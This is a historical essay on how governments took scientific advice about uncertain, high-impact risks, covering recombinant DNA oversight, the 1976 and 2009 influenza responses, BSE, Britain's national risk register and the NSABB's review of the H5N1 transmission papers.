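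In July 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). After objections, the RAC survived but lost its power to approve or reject trials. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a metabolic disorder, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The RAC had approved the trial without knowing that parts of it would break the rules, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). His death strengthened support for public review, but it also showed that a committee could learn little about a trial from reading its plan.

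NIH had asked for the Institute of Medicine's study because the RAC's work increasingly overlapped with that of the FDA and hospital committees. In the previous year the RAC had selected only 20% of proposed trials for extra review. The institute recommended reserving such reviews for exceptional cases. NIH later ended them altogether. The RAC's successor, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, first met in December 2019.

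Hammond (2020) points out in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* that the old committee had also been the highest level of American review for laboratory experiments with new kinds of risk. The case for ending duplicate reviews of gene therapy did not apply to that role. The new committee advises on broad questions instead. In 2021, for example, it reported on gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would.

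In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and organisms intended for release. Writing in Science that year, the historian Benjamin Hurlbut criticised the habit of letting scientists decide which risks deserve public attention, a habit he traces to the 1975 meeting.

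The participants also discussed mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Two months earlier, 38 scientists had warned in Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such cells, and had argued that nobody should make them without strong evidence of safety. Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror life and had stopped.

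## Influenza pandemics that were milder than feared, 1976 and 2009

Unlike the recombinant DNA scientists, influenza advisers had real disasters to learn from. The pandemic of 1918 killed about 500,000 Americans, and milder ones followed in 1957 and 1968. But three pandemics are very few to generalise from, and in 1976 American advisers drew stronger conclusions from them than the evidence supported. Health secretary Joseph Califano later commissioned the fullest account of the episode, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), from a political scientist and a doctor at Harvard.

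### Fort Dix and the March meeting

In January 1976 many recruits fell ill at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One died after refusing to go to hospital and going on an overnight hike. Most of the influenza cases were a familiar strain, but on 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four men, including the one who died. Experts believed a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had any immunity to it. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it from one another.

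Doctors then looked for the virus elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, and found no other spread between people. Many specialists still expected a pandemic soon. They assumed that a change this large in the virus's surface proteins always led to one, and some thought pandemics came about every 11 years.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices met on 10 March 1976. Its members were outside experts, but CDC's director, David Sencer, controlled their nomination, chaired the meeting and supplied the staff. The members agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but nobody asked for or offered a number at the meeting. Few expected the virus to be severe, though none would rule it out.

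One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of preparing to vaccinate everyone. He got no answer. Sencer's staff had dismissed storage the day before, because a vaccine takes two weeks to produce immunity and air travellers could spread the virus faster than that.

### From a possibility to a prediction

By 13 March Sencer had written a nine-page memo for his superiors. In it he described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and offered four options, framing three so that the reader would reject them. The fourth was to buy vaccine for the whole population and give it within three months. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and needed to secure their supply, so Sencer wanted a decision within two weeks.

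When Health Secretary David Mathews asked what the probability was, an aide told him it was unknown. Mathews then wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He was presenting a severe pandemic as certain, although private estimates five days earlier had put the odds against any pandemic at four to one or more.

President Ford's staff doubted that he could reject the memo's proposal. If the memo leaked, he would seem to have put saving money ahead of saving lives, and one aide called the memo "a gun to our head". On 24 March Ford met a group of experts that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines. Alexander was not invited. Ford asked for a show of hands, and the vote for vaccination was unanimous. He asked for objections and heard none, then offered to listen to doubts in private. One expert later regretted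 keeping quiet. Ford went straight from the meeting to the press room and announced a $135 million plan to vaccinate every American.

Thirty years later, Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). They write that CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that one of Mathews' staff brought it up. But Sencer's memo gave the American death toll from 1918 in the second item on its list of facts.

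### The programme and its halt

Vaccination did not start until 1 October. Trials had shown that one dose did not protect children, and insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers until Congress made the government liable for most claims. On 11 October three elderly people died after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. The vaccine had not killed them, and CDC had expected some old people to die by coincidence soon after vaccination, but it had not prepared the public for this.

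Even so, more than 40 million people had their shots by mid-December, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. In that time doctors found one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

They also began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes paralysis and is occasionally fatal. CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* puts the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 among 40 million. An estimate from January 1977 put the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. These risks would have been worth taking for protection during a pandemic, but there was no pandemic, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. Califano dismissed Sencer in February 1977.

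### Making vaccine and giving it

The advisers never wrote down what they expected the programme to achieve. A rough version of the sum needs only a few assumptions:

- A severe pandemic would kill 500,000 Americans, as in 1918. The population had doubled since then, but doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed influenza.
- Vaccinating 200 million people in advance would save half of them, or 250,000.
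- Storing the vaccine until a second outbreak would save only 150,000, because of the delay.
- Vaccinating 200 million people would itself kill about 100, through Guillain-Barré syndrome. Ford's advisers did not warn him of any such harm in March.

If *p* is the chance of a severe pandemic, vaccinating in advance saves 250,000*p* − 100 lives on average. Storing the vaccine and using it only if the pandemic comes saves 150,000*p* − 100*p* lives.

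| Expected lives saved | *p* = 2% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Make the vaccine and store it | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Vaccinate everyone in advance | 4,900 | 49,900 |

Making the 1976 vaccine was clearly worthwhile. It cost about $100 million, or roughly $33,000 for each expected life saved, even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2%. The decision was also urgent because manufacturers needed a supply of eggs in which to grow the vaccine.

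Vaccinating in advance comes out ahead too, which is a real point in Sencer's favour. But the advisers' 2% to 20% was the chance that the virus would spread at all, and whether it would be severe was a separate question. On these assumptions, vaccinating in advance beats storage only if *p* is above about 1 in 1,000. With a 2% chance of spread, and a 2% chance that a virus that spread would be severe, *p* is only 1 in 2,500. (A mild pandemic would also kill people, so this somewhat understates the case for acting early.)

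Officials did not need to decide in March 1976 whether the chance of a pandemic was high enough to justify injecting healthy people. They could have decided in October, when the chance had fallen because the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak.

Outside academics published a calculation of whether vaccination was worth its cost, but only on 30 September, the day before vaccination began. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) collected anonymous estimates from experts, including some involved in the decision. Assuming a 10% chance of an epidemic and a cost of $1 per person, they calculated that a programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. A Gallup poll published in August had found that 53% of Americans intended to get it.

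The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that such programmes should be formally re-evaluated at each step. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed this one in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg thought reviews were of little use unless officials had written down their assumptions beforehand. Without such a list, Ford could ask only whether a pandemic was still possible, and the answer was always yes. They suggested a trigger for mass vaccination that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sceptical state officials told them that states could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of such a trigger.

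The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended waiting in 1976, which turned out to be right. But Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes the recommendation to member states' limited capacity to produce vaccine, so it is weak evidence that WHO's advisers judged the risk better.

### PCAST's scenario for 2009

In April 2009 another new influenza virus, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and soon spread to other continents. This time only its severity was in doubt. That May, Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* that acting early does a small but nearly certain harm, while the harm from the epidemic is still unknown.

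President Obama asked PCAST for advice in late June. Its working group included Marc Lipsitch, Harvey Fineberg and the head of vaccine research at the drug company Wyeth. PCAST's *Report to the President on U.S. Preparations for 2009-H1N1 Influenza* (2009), dated 7 August, set out a "plausible scenario" for the autumn and winter, and called it "a planning scenario, not a prediction". In it, 60 to 120 million Americans would have symptoms, up to 1.8 million would go to hospital and 30,000 to 90,000 would die, most of them children and young adults.

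Some journalists misreported PCAST's scenario. EHS Today's *President's Advisors Predict as many as 90,000 H1N1 Flu Deaths* called it a prediction in the headline. Scientific American's *More than half of U.S. may get H1N1 this fall and winter* included the disclaimer that it was not a prediction, but gave the share of people infected as 40–60% instead of PCAST's 30–50%. PCAST was partly to blame. It gave no probability for its scenario and elsewhere wrote of the "predicted fall resurgence", so readers could not tell whether 90,000 deaths was likely or remote.

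CDC later estimated between 8,870 and 18,300 American deaths, according to Troy's *Heading Off the Next Pandemic*. The top of that range is well below the bottom of PCAST's range. CDC's estimate of about 61 million cases was just inside PCAST's scenario, so PCAST was roughly right about how many people would fall ill but greatly overestimated how severe the illness would be. It was also right that the young would suffer most.

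PCAST also warned that the epidemic might peak in mid-October, just as the first large supplies of vaccine arrived, and urged the government to have some ready a month earlier. The peak came in late October, before most of the vaccine arrived. The working group had learned something from 1976. It advised on how to make decisions about vaccination and school closures, but left the decisions themselves until more evidence came in.

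### Britain's 65,000 deaths

British planners had prepared for an influenza pandemic that, at worst, would cause 750,000 additional deaths (Hine, 2010, *The 2009 influenza pandemic*). In July 2009 the chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, said that up to 65,000 deaths from H1N1 was a reasonable worst-case scenario, not a prediction (The Independent, *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*). Officials cut the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October as data came in. By March 2010 there were 457 known deaths.

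Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* compares the 457 pandemic deaths with the 12,000 deaths a year that officials usually attribute to seasonal influenza. The comparison exaggerates how mild the pandemic was, because the 457 were individually identified cases, while the 12,000 is a statistical estimate that includes people who were never tested.

The four British governments asked Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer of Wales, to review the response. She found it "proportionate and effective", but three of her criticisms concerned scientific advice. She said ministers had expected too much of mathematical models, which she thought could not be reliable until there was enough data, although they later became extremely accurate. She also said that the mix of disciplines on SAGE needed review, and that officials short of information tended to assume the worst case and spend accordingly.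 Hine wanted ministers to choose deliberately between that approach and planning for the most likely outcome, with changes of course if events required them. She also asked for the term "reasonable worst case" to be reworked, according to Straight Statistics' *Dame Deirdre's still-unanswered questions on swine flu*.

Williams (2010) reported for Public Finance that the 2009 pandemic cost the British public sector £1.2 billion, of which £655 million was spent on preparations before the virus appeared. That leaves about £545 million for the response. If there was a 5% chance of 65,000 deaths and the response would have prevented half of them, it would have saved about 1,600 lives on average, at roughly £335,000 each. The government was willing to spend about £1.6 million to prevent a death on the roads, so the response was reasonable insurance even if it was only a quarter as effective as assumed.

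The government bought its vaccine on poor terms. Its contract with GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the main supplier, had no break clause, so it could not cancel when the danger receded. The Independent reported that the government received 23.9 million doses from GSK and 5 million from Baxter, whose contract had such a clause. CIDRAP's *UK pandemic review cites lessons learned for future planning* (2010) notes that Hine recommended break clauses in all future vaccine contracts. Researchers later linked GSK's vaccine to narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in about 1 in 55,000 doses given to English children.

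### Whether industry influenced the World Health Organization

WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009, and the declaration triggered vaccine contracts that several governments had signed in advance. WHO acted on the advice of an emergency committee whose members' names it kept secret, saying this protected them from outside pressure.

A year later the British Medical Journal and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that three scientists who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had taken money from Roche or GSK. Both companies made antiviral drugs that governments were stockpiling. The scientists had disclosed such payments elsewhere, but WHO had not disclosed them with the guidance. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason.

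Critics also complained that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic just before declaring one. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story argued that WHO had dropped the requirements that the virus be completely new and cause severe disease. The doctors blamed rigid planning rather than a conspiracy.

WHO's review committee, chaired by Fineberg, replied in May 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, and said that no critic had produced direct evidence of it. WHO's formal definition of a pandemic had depended on how far a virus spread, while the mention of enormous numbers of deaths came from a web page that WHO changed during the outbreak. But the committee also criticised WHO for keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret throughout the pandemic, handling conflicts of interest poorly and having no good measure of severity.

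The reply is convincing about the definition but less so about influence, because outsiders could hardly look for conflicts of interest among advisers they could not identify. Fineberg had co-written the best-known study of an earlier overreaction, but he was not a complete outsider, since he had just advised the American government on the same pandemic. The accusation was never proved, and WHO could have avoided much of it by publishing its advisers' names and interests at the start.

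### Whether the false alarms made later warnings less credible

Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, although they concede that the decision to start vaccinating in 1976 deserves "serious question and debate". Their rule works well for buying vaccine, since unused doses cost only money, but less well for injecting millions of healthy people, who may be harmed and may trust the next warning less.

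Claims that trust was lost are more common than good evidence of it. Neustadt and Fineberg thought CDC had damaged its standing with doctors, journalists and Congress, but they relied mainly on interviews and admitted that nobody had good information about the wider public. Officials in 2009 paid close attention to the lessons of 1976. Gerwin (2012), in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, still found a gap between the government's messages and what people believed about the vaccine's safety, although this does not show that memories of 1976 caused the gap.

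The French government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for the 2009 pandemic and used about 6 million. In national surveys, the share of adults who opposed vaccination in general rose from under 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. The surveys measured trust in vaccines rather than in warnings, and they could not separate the effect of a mild pandemic from that of a badly run vaccination campaign.

Governments continued to take influenza seriously. Britain's Department of Health drew on the experience of 2009 in its *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011*, and the country was still relying on that influenza plan when COVID-19 arrived in 2020.

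## British advice from BSE to the national risk register, 1988 to 2021

The influenza advisers of 1976 and 2009 prepared for far more deaths than occurred. British advisers thought BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, was very unlikely to kill people, but it killed 178 people in Britain. The episode changed how British governments take scientific advice more than any other before Covid-19.

### The Southwood working party

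Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) in November 1986. Within about a year they suspected that the cause was meat and bone meal, a protein feed made from the remains of slaughtered animals, including cattle. One infected carcass could therefore infect many more animals.

Nobody knew whether people could catch BSE from beef. In June 1988 the government set up a working party of four scientists under Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. None of them specialised in diseases of this type. Agriculture minister John MacGregor banned the feed for cattle and sheep from 18 July without waiting for their advice. In August, on the working party's early advice, the ministry began destroying cattle that showed symptoms.

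The working party reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health, but added that if this judgement was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". Its main evidence was that nobody had found any sign of people catching scrapie, a related disease of sheep that had been in Britain for over 200 years.

This comparison was reasonable but weak. If BSE was scrapie that had crossed into cattle, it had already changed hosts once and might do so again. If it came from somewhere else, 200 years of eating mutton provided no evidence about it. The working party also expected 17,000 to 20,000 cases in cattle, but Britain eventually confirmed more than 180,000.

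The members recommended keeping cattle brain and similar offal out of baby food, but did not extend this to other food. Southwood told New Scientist in 1996 that they had thought the ministry would not accept a wider ban. If so, they had softened their advice before ministers saw it, and a reader of the report could not have known this.

### From a judgement to a reassurance

People often accuse ministers of repeating only the comforting half of Southwood's conclusion. Hansard (1989) shows that they dropped the warning gradually, over less than six weeks. An answer in the House of Lords on 28 February and MacGregor's written answer of 10 March gave both halves, though both softened "extremely serious" to "serious". On 4 April, when an MP asked about the danger of eating cattle that were incubating BSE, a junior minister, Donald Thompson, replied only that Southwood thought any effect on human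 health most unlikely.

In June MacGregor told Parliament that the working party regarded the risk as remote, and described his plan to ban cattle brain, spinal cord and some other offal from all human food as a matter of "extreme prudence" (Hansard, 13 June). The ban, which took effect in November, went well beyond Southwood's advice and probably saved more lives than anything else the government did. But slaughterhouses had little reason to take great care over a measure that ministers presented as hardly necessary. In 1995 inspectors were still finding pieces of spinal cord on carcasses.

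New evidence did not change the message much. In May 1990 vets reported a similar disease in a domestic cat, which suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie did not. The chief medical officer said everyone could eat beef safely, and MacGregor's successor, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

On 20 March 1996 Health Secretary Stephen Dorrell told Parliament that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disorder. The government's advisers thought BSE was the most likely cause. The European Union banned British beef exports a week later, and Britain went on to slaughter more than four million cattle. Because the disease can take many years to appear, nobody knew how many people it would kill. In 2000 Azra Ghani, Neil Ferguson and colleagues estimated in Nature that the total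 would be between 63 and 136,000. Such a wide range was hard to plan with, but it honestly reflected the uncertainty. The actual number has so far fallen near the bottom of the range.

### The Phillips inquiry

In December 1997 a new government announced an inquiry under the judge Nicholas Phillips. The inquiry was due to finish in a year but took almost three, and published its 16-volume report on 26 October 2000. The Centre for Scientific Archives (2024), in its catalogue of Southwood's papers, calls the working party and its report "pivotal" to the inquiry.

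Phillips found that ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk was remote and had not lied. They worried more about panic than about being wrong. He thought their campaign of reassurance was a mistake, because people felt betrayed in 1996. Officials had also treated Southwood's report as settled science for years, although it was a provisional opinion based on very little evidence.

Southwood, in *'Too secret...too late'*, was harsher on the agriculture ministry, MAFF. He thought it had been too soft on industry and too secretive, had tried to keep research in-house and had read scientific advice too optimistically. He conceded that people might never know whether lax enforcement after 1989 had caused any deaths. MAFF was responsible for both promoting farming and protecting consumers, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated reactors. The government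 moved responsibility for food safety to a separate Food Standards Agency in 2000 and abolished MAFF a year later.

Phillips concluded that a committee should explain its reasoning in terms a layperson can follow, state its uncertainty and publish its advice. He said a department needs enough scientists of its own to question that advice, and ministers should not use a committee to make policy for them. He also thought the public would respond sensibly to an honest account of uncertainty. These rules address the failures after February 1989 better than the earlier ones, since Southwood's group did state its uncertainty and publish its advice. The group might have reached a different conclusion if it had included scrapie specialists, or had recommended what it thought right instead of what it thought the ministry would accept.

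### The guidelines on scientific advice

Robert May, an ecologist, was Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) from 1995 to 2000. In March 1997, before Phillips reported, he issued short guidelines to departments on using scientific advice. He said they should look for problems early, consult a wide range of experts, including some from outside the obvious discipline, and publish the advice along with its uncertainties. He revised the guidelines in July 2000, and later GCSAs revised them again in 2005 and 2010. A code of practice for advisory committees followed in 2001.

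The guidelines were not law, so a department that ignored them risked little more than criticism. They also did not settle what would happen to an adviser who disagreed with ministers in public. In October 2009 Home Secretary Alan Johnson dismissed David Nutt, the chair of the drugs advisory council, for criticising government policy. After protests from scientists, the government published principles in 2010 in which it promised advisers academic freedom but also told both sides not to undermine "mutual trust". A minister could easily use that phrase against another adviser who criticised policy.

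### How Britain ranks rare dangers

May's first rule, to look for problems early, is difficult to apply to dangers that have never occurred. Since 2005 the government has compared such dangers in a classified document, now called the National Security Risk Assessment. It has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. The House of Lords select committee on risk planning set out how officials produced the 2019 assessment, which covered about 130 risks:

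1. Each department looks for dangers in its own field and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each one.
2. Expert groups review the scenario.
3. The department scores the scenario's likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5. One extra point means ten times the likelihood or ten times the impact.
4. Departmental chief scientists, the GCSA and ministers check the results, and officials plot every risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

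The worst-case scenario is a subjective choice, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst imaginable one. Planners need a definite scenario because a hospital cannot prepare for anything from a dozen patients to a million. But they then use one scenario to represent every form the danger could take, and for pandemics they concentrated on influenza.

John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2008 to 2013, told the committee that the impact score was not meaningful because it averaged several kinds of harm. Officials scored seven kinds, including harm to people, economic damage and effects on international relations. A disease that scored 5 for harm to people and 2 for each of the other six would average 2.4. On a scale where each point means a tenfold increase, that average would understate the harm to people by a factor of several hundred.

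The likelihood score covered only the next two years. A danger with a 1 in 200 chance of occurring each year has about a 1% chance of occurring within two years, but a 12% chance within 25 years. Some preparations, such as building reservoirs and vaccine factories, also take longer than two years. Roger Hargreaves, whose Cabinet Office secretariat ran the assessment, defended the short window because forecasts become vaguer over longer periods. Patrick Vallance, the GCSA at the time, thought that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer".

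### How a risk drops off the grid

A risk can also be left out because experts are unsure how likely it is. The committee heard that uncertainty about likelihood can span a factor of ten or more, which is at least one point on the scale. In an example with invented numbers, a score of 1 covers chances from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 over two years, each higher score covers chances ten times larger, and officials leave out anything below 1 in 100,000.

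Experts are considering a new technology that could kill a million people. They are 90% confident that they understand it, in which case the chance of disaster over two years is one in a million. If they have misunderstood it, the chance is 1 in 500. Asked for their best estimate, they say one in a million, and the risk drops off the grid. But the overall chance is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0002

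or 1 in 5,000. The table compares this with a well-understood flood.

| | Flood | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the chance | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | None (left out) |
| Overall chance | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 50 | 200 |

The missing risk is four times as large as the one officials plan for. This calculation applies the reasoning of Ord and colleagues to a civil service form, and it has the same weakness, since experts have little basis for the 10% or the 1 in 500. Officials could at least plot such a risk as a long bar, instead of plotting a dot or leaving a blank, so that ministers would see that nobody knows how likely it is.

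In April 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed most of Europe's airspace for about six days. Geologists knew that Icelandic eruptions could affect Britain, but officials did not add volcanic ash to the national risk register until afterwards.

### The Blackett Review

The Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence then asked Beddington's office how to deal with unlikely disasters. The Government Office for Science responded with the *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks*, published on 13 January 2012. Its 13 panel members all came from outside government and included the statistician David Spiegelhalter and specialists in insurance and natural hazards.

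The panel was most useful in explaining why experts overlook rare dangers. A danger may fall between two disciplines. Experts may dismiss evidence because their colleagues would think the idea far-fetched, and those who dislike being wrong may say nothing until they have all the facts, by which time the decision has been made. The panel suggested mixing people from different fields and encouraging them to speak candidly. It also suggested using red teams to look for weaknesses in plans and asking a set of questions about surprising evidence, such as whether it came from more than one independent source.

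Seven of the eleven recommendations were for all departments, which were advised to make more use of outside experts, balance spending on unlikely disasters against spending on other risks, improve their warning systems, and check whether their precautions worked. They were also advised to use probabilities where they had them, learn from near misses, and bring in behavioural scientists and experts in communicating risk.

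The other four recommendations were for the Cabinet Office. It should have experts scrutinise the national assessment more closely, and encourage departments to keep lists of suitable experts and try other ways of estimating likelihood and impact. It should also look for risks that share a cause or make each other worse. The panel's example of risks making each other worse was the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which coincided with a tropical storm. Rain made the ash on people's roofs so heavy that the roofs collapsed.

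These suggestions were sensible, but many had no deadline or test of success, and the panel left the government to decide what to do about each one. The panel was less helpful on spending, because its diagram of when a precaution is worth buying compared the cost of the precaution with the cost of the damage but left out the probability of the damage, which is the main difficulty with rare events.

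Evidence to the Lords committee nine years later suggests that the government partly adopted the review. Departmental chief scientists reviewed the scores, and nine expert groups examined risks that crossed departmental boundaries. But the public could not easily find out who belonged to the groups, and some agencies in one of them, the Natural Hazards Partnership, lacked the security clearance to see the whole assessment. Hargreaves said that finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round". Officials still mostly assessed risks one at a time. Spiegelhalter asked the Lords for a red team to challenge the assessment, a method his panel had described in 2012.

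### A chapter on human extinction

Mark Walport, who succeeded Beddington as GCSA, published his first annual report, on innovation and risk, in November 2014. A companion volume of evidence included a chapter by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord on "existential" risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. They argued that humanity's long survival suggests natural extinction risks are low, but gives little reassurance about technologies that are only decades old or do not yet exist, such as engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Every country would benefit from reducing such risks, so each has an incentive to leave the work to others.

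The chapter brought an unusual subject into an official publication, but it expressed its authors' views rather than government policy. The main report was titled *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It*, and Walport was at least as concerned about regulators who block useful technologies. He made the same point to the Lords committee in 2020, saying that regulators are blamed for harm they fail to stop but not for benefits they prevent. This warning is fair for ordinary products but has less force for risks to human survival, because nobody would be left to blame the regulator.

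### The Lords report and the government's answer

When the Lords committee reported in December 2021, the country was nearly two years into a pandemic for which it had prepared badly. The committee thought the grid could mislead ministers into false confidence. It wanted a five-year outlook for most risks, a 15-year one for unlikely or slow-moving dangers, and several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms. It also recommended publishing the less secret version of the assessment unless doing so would directly harm national security. Members had read that version and thought much of it did not need to be secret, but outside scientists still could not check most of the reasoning two decades after the Phillips report.

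The committee also revived a scheme by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn, which the Blackett panel had described. Renn groups risks by how governments need to manage them, based on, for example, whether the damage is reversible or appears only after a long delay. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of the scheme.

Better scores would not have made ministers spend money. An unlikely disaster will probably not happen while a given minister is in office, and the Treasury's rules for comparing costs and benefits give less weight to future benefits. At the standard discount rate of 3.5% a year, preventing £1 of damage 30 years from now is worth about 36p today. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, doubted that even a minister for resilience could persuade a chancellor to pay for something that was not happening.

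The committee therefore proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience outside the ministries, under a Government Chief Risk Officer. Unlike the Cabinet Office secretariat, the office would have the power to audit departments' preparations. It would also set standards and publish its own analysis, with a standing council of experts to challenge it. Ord and two colleagues had made a similar proposal that June in *Future Proof*, a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They borrowed the "three lines of defence" that many companies use, in which the people who run an activity manage its risks, a central risk office checks on them, and independent auditors check both.

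Under the Lords' design, the same office would have written the standards and audited departments against them. It would have had no money to spend on preparations. Its main power would have been to embarrass ministers in public, though that might still have been more than the existing system could do.

In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, the government created a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament an annual statement on risk, but it did not commit to the new office. It accepted much of the criticism of the method. The register of August 2023 described 89 risks in more detail than before and covered the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, though still only the next two for deliberate attacks. In July 2025 the government published a separate analysis of long-term risks.

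The new grid still does not separate large disasters from enormous ones. Its lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2%, and its highest score for deaths covers everything above 1,000. A 1 in 600 chance of 1,200 deaths therefore scores the same on both measures as a 1 in 10,000 chance of ten million deaths, even though the average expected toll is two deaths for the first and a thousand for the second.

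## Advice on dangerous pathogen research, 2004 to 2026

Some research on dangerous germs may help prevent a pandemic, but it may also start one. Scientists study how animal viruses could adapt to people, hoping to spot threatening strains early and prepare vaccines. They sometimes do this by giving a virus an ability it lacks in nature, which is called gain-of-function research. A worker could catch the altered virus and carry it out of the laboratory, or someone could use the published results to make a weapon.

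American officials call such work "dual-use". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, the government defines this as research with a legitimate purpose that someone could misuse to threaten public health or national security. Much research on how germs cause disease fits that definition to some degree, so advisers have to decide which research is dangerous enough to count. Their mistakes are hard to correct because no government can recall a published method. A committee also cannot fully explain why a paper is dangerous without drawing attention to the dangerous part.

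### A board that can only advise

Australian researchers were trying to make mice infertile in 2001 when they accidentally produced a virus that killed even vaccinated mice. That autumn, anthrax sent through the US mail killed five people, and investigators traced the bacteria to a US Army laboratory. A National Academies committee led by Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then studied how to prevent the misuse of biology without holding back research. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, proposed that reviewers screen seven kinds of experiments before the work began, and that the health department set up a national board to guide the system.

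The department announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in March 2004. The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members and chooses the chair, according to the charter on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page. NIH, as the sponsoring agency, supplies the staff and approves every agenda. It also funds much of the research the board advises on. Critics had seen the same conflict of interest in the recombinant DNA committee. Unlike that committee in its early years, the NSABB has never had the power to approve or stop an experiment.

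The board's budget and staff have also shrunk. The government originally planned a budget of $2.8 million a year and a staff of 13, according to California Healthline's *HHS Secretary Thompson Announces New National Science Advisory Board on Bioterrorism Research*. The 2024 charter allows $147,127 a year, plus a fifth of one employee's time.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) saw the work only after the teams had finished the experiments and sent their papers to Science and Nature, so it could advise only on what to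 publish.

In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised Science and Nature to publish the general findings of two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, but to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals delayed publication. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause lasted about a year.

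Leaving out the details would have required a way to share them with the scientists and health officials who needed them, but none existed. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their results, and most participants favoured publishing in full later. Waters reported in *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered* that Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had helped fund the work, announced on 29 February that the government would ask the board to look again.

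According to NSABB (2012), the board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March to review revised versions of both papers. It now unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm and that the details could help countries watch for dangerous strains. One clarification was that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died.

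Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, had voted with the minority on Fouchier's paper. In a leaked letter to NIH, he wrote that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, published by CIDRAP, the research centre he directs. He also called the security briefing "incomplete" and "useless", according to 660 CityNews's *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). Amy Patterson of NIH replied that officials had not wanted to steer the board towards any "right answer". According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, she said Osterholm had misunderstood the meeting, because the board's task was to judge the new manuscripts, not to reconsider its advice on the old ones.

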